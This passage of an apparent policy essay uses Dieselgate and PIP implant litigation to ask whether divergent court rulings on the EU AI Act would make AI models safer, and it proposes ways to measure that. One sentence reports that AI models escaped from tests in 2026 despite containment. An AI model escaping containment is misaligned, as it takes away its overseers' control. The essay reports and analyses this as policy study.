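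The authority and Volkswagen appealed and lost in September 2025. The higher court found two illegal devices in the update and ordered the authority to demand a fix from Volkswagen, according to dpa-AFX's *OVG* (2025). The ruling came nine years after the approval and was not yet final. The update was itself a repair made after the original scandal.

The Deutsche Umwelthilfe case is the best precedent for a second check on a lenient regulator, but it depended on the group's right to sue. The Court of Justice based that right partly on an international treaty on access to justice in environmental matters. AI safety groups have no comparable treaty to rely on if the AI Office accepts a weak safeguard.

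Car buyers sued separately for compensation, as *QB v Mercedes-Benz* entitles them to do. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed manufacturers to escape liability if they had made an unavoidable mistake about the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) that an official approval does not free a manufacturer from liability. Approval of a car does not necessarily mean that the authority agreed with the manufacturer about the device.

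German courts still reached different results. Less than three months later, in the LG Passau's *Endurteil v. 21.10.2025* (2025), the regional court found no negligence where the authority had examined the vehicles and raised no objection. In the OLG München's *Endurteil v. 11.02.2026* (2026), the higher regional court in Munich treated damages of 10% of the purchase price as appropriate for an average case. The Passau ruling is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's reasoning. But the two German cases involved different engines, and the Munich judges noted the lack of a full explanation of how the supposedly approved device worked. Different facts may therefore partly explain the different results.

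The clearest remaining divergence is between the EU and Britain. In July 2026 the High Court in London decided that a defeat device must sense test conditions and be meant to make the emission controls work better during a test. A 2022 Court of Justice ruling on thermal windows no longer binds British courts, and the judge declined to follow it because she found errors in its facts and reasoning (Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026)).

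The judge rejected most of the claims. Most would still have failed on a broader reading of the law, but she would have found more illegal devices, including at least one in the cars of each lead manufacturer. In October the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026)).

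Obtaining documents through the lawsuits has also been slow. Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked for the German authority's approval and recall decisions on more than 120 vehicle models. It won a ruling in 2018 that such documents must be public, but Mercedes later sued to stop a release. A court did not reject that lawsuit until 27 November 2026, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig*. The group accuses Mercedes of deliberately delaying.

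Diesel cars have one great advantage for safety researchers, who can measure the exhaust without asking the manufacturer. For *Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars*, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group that helped to expose Volkswagen, combined data from government tests, independent tests and roadside sensors. The ICCT identified 66 models with strategies that now count as illegal under the Court of Justice's rulings, and estimated that 13 million cars of models with "extreme" emissions were still in use (FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe's roads*).

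The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) estimates in *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices* that excess emissions from suspect diesel vehicles caused 124,000 early deaths in the EU and the UK between 2009 and 2024, with a range of 75,000 to 216,000. The study, commissioned by the environmental law group ClientEarth, projects another 81,000 deaths by 2040 without intervention, an average of about 5,000 a year. That average gives a sense of how many deaths each year of delay may cause, although awarding damages to buyers does not reduce their cars' emissions.

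### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them around the world. The implants needed certification to be sold in the EU, so PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities discovered the fraud, and PIP soon became insolvent. Many women therefore sued the certifier.

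One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a certifier has to do. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine implants or check a manufacturer's business records, but did have to act on evidence that a product might not meet the rules.

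The Court also confirmed that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from the certifier (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Taylor Wessing (2017) suggested that the ruling might create more uncertainty, because each country has its own rules on fault.

German and French courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland a reason to investigate further. In a different PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that patients can in principle sue a careless certifier under section 823(2), the German rule on protective laws. In France, a court in Toulon found the certifier liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that judgment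 in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

These rulings determined who received compensation, but they cannot have caused the injuries, because PIP had stopped selling implants three years before the Toulon judgment. They also show the limits of a preliminary reference, since after 2017 the French and German judges had the same answer from the EU Court of Justice about the certifier's duties but still had to apply their own liability rules and assess the evidence. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, similarly sees the PIP cases as evidence that it is hard to link checks before a product's sale to liability afterwards.

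The legislature addressed the safety problem more directly with the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which requires certifiers to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. Certifiers could have audited PIP this way without a court first deciding who should compensate the victims.

### Harm from disagreement and harm from weak supervision

In both cases, most of the harm came from weak supervision. PIP deceived a certifier that made no unannounced inspections of the company. Authorities approved diesel cars on the basis of a test that did not reflect ordinary driving. CREA's estimate starts in 2009, six years before the Volkswagen scandal, so many of the deaths it counts occurred before courts and authorities began to argue about thermal windows.

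In the Golf Plus case, what each reading required mattered more for safety than whether the readings matched. If the German courts had accepted the authority's view, there would have been no divergence, and the cars would have gone on polluting with official approval. There would also have been no divergence if the authority had taken the Court of Justice's stricter view in 2016, but it would then have refused the update. The disagreement eventually led to the safer reading.

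The disagreement itself may still cause some harm. Manufacturers could cite the authority's approvals while contesting the courts' stricter view, and owners had little reason to seek a repair while the law was unsettled. Manufacturers now have less legal reason to recall a car with a thermal window in Britain than in the EU. Nobody can say how many of the deaths these delays caused, because an authority that agreed with the courts might also have acted slowly.

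In the AI incidents of 2026, models escaped from tests although no court was known to disagree with the Commission about how to secure them. Poor containment can therefore cause harm without divergent rulings.

### What would count as evidence for AI models

There is no direct evidence yet on whether divergent rulings make AI models more or less safe. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it is uncertain whether any court has ruled on Article 55. Researchers cannot measure how a conflict over the article affects safety without a real one to study.

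If a conflict does arise, the four outcomes need measuring before and after it. Suppose a German court demands more testing for harmful manipulation than the AI Office does. Researchers could compare developers' tests for manipulation with their tests for cyber offence, which the ruling does not cover:

| Expert hours per model | Before the ruling | After, if total effort grows | After, if staff move |
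|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Cyber offence | 500 | 550 | 350 |
| Total | 900 | 1,150 | 950 |

If total testing effort grows, the ruling may have added about 150 hours of manipulation testing, because cyber testing also grew by 50 hours without the ruling. If staff instead move from cyber testing to manipulation testing, the model gets more testing for manipulation but much less for cyber risks. A regulator that looked only at manipulation testing would see the same improvement in both cases.

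More hours of testing do not guarantee better tests, so outside experts would also have to examine the models and count the dangerous abilities the developers missed. They would need to try the same attacks on the safeguards before and after the ruling. They could also compare the developer's first report of an incident with what the victims and later investigators found. A longer delay before reporting, or more missing facts, would support the worry about guarded disclosure.

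Researchers would also need cases in which a court and the AI Office agree, to separate the effect of divergent rulings from the effect of lawsuits in general. If developers become equally guarded in those cases, the lawsuits are the cause, and making courts follow the Commission would not solve the problem. The argument for having one interpreter is much stronger if developers become guarded only when the readings conflict.

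The AI Office is best placed to collect this information, because it already receives providers' incident and model reports. It could publish some averages, but only a few companies make the most capable models, so readers might easily guess which one was slow to report. Giving independent researchers confidential access would work better. Even then, researchers would learn little from one ruling, because models and tests change every few months for reasons unrelated to any court.
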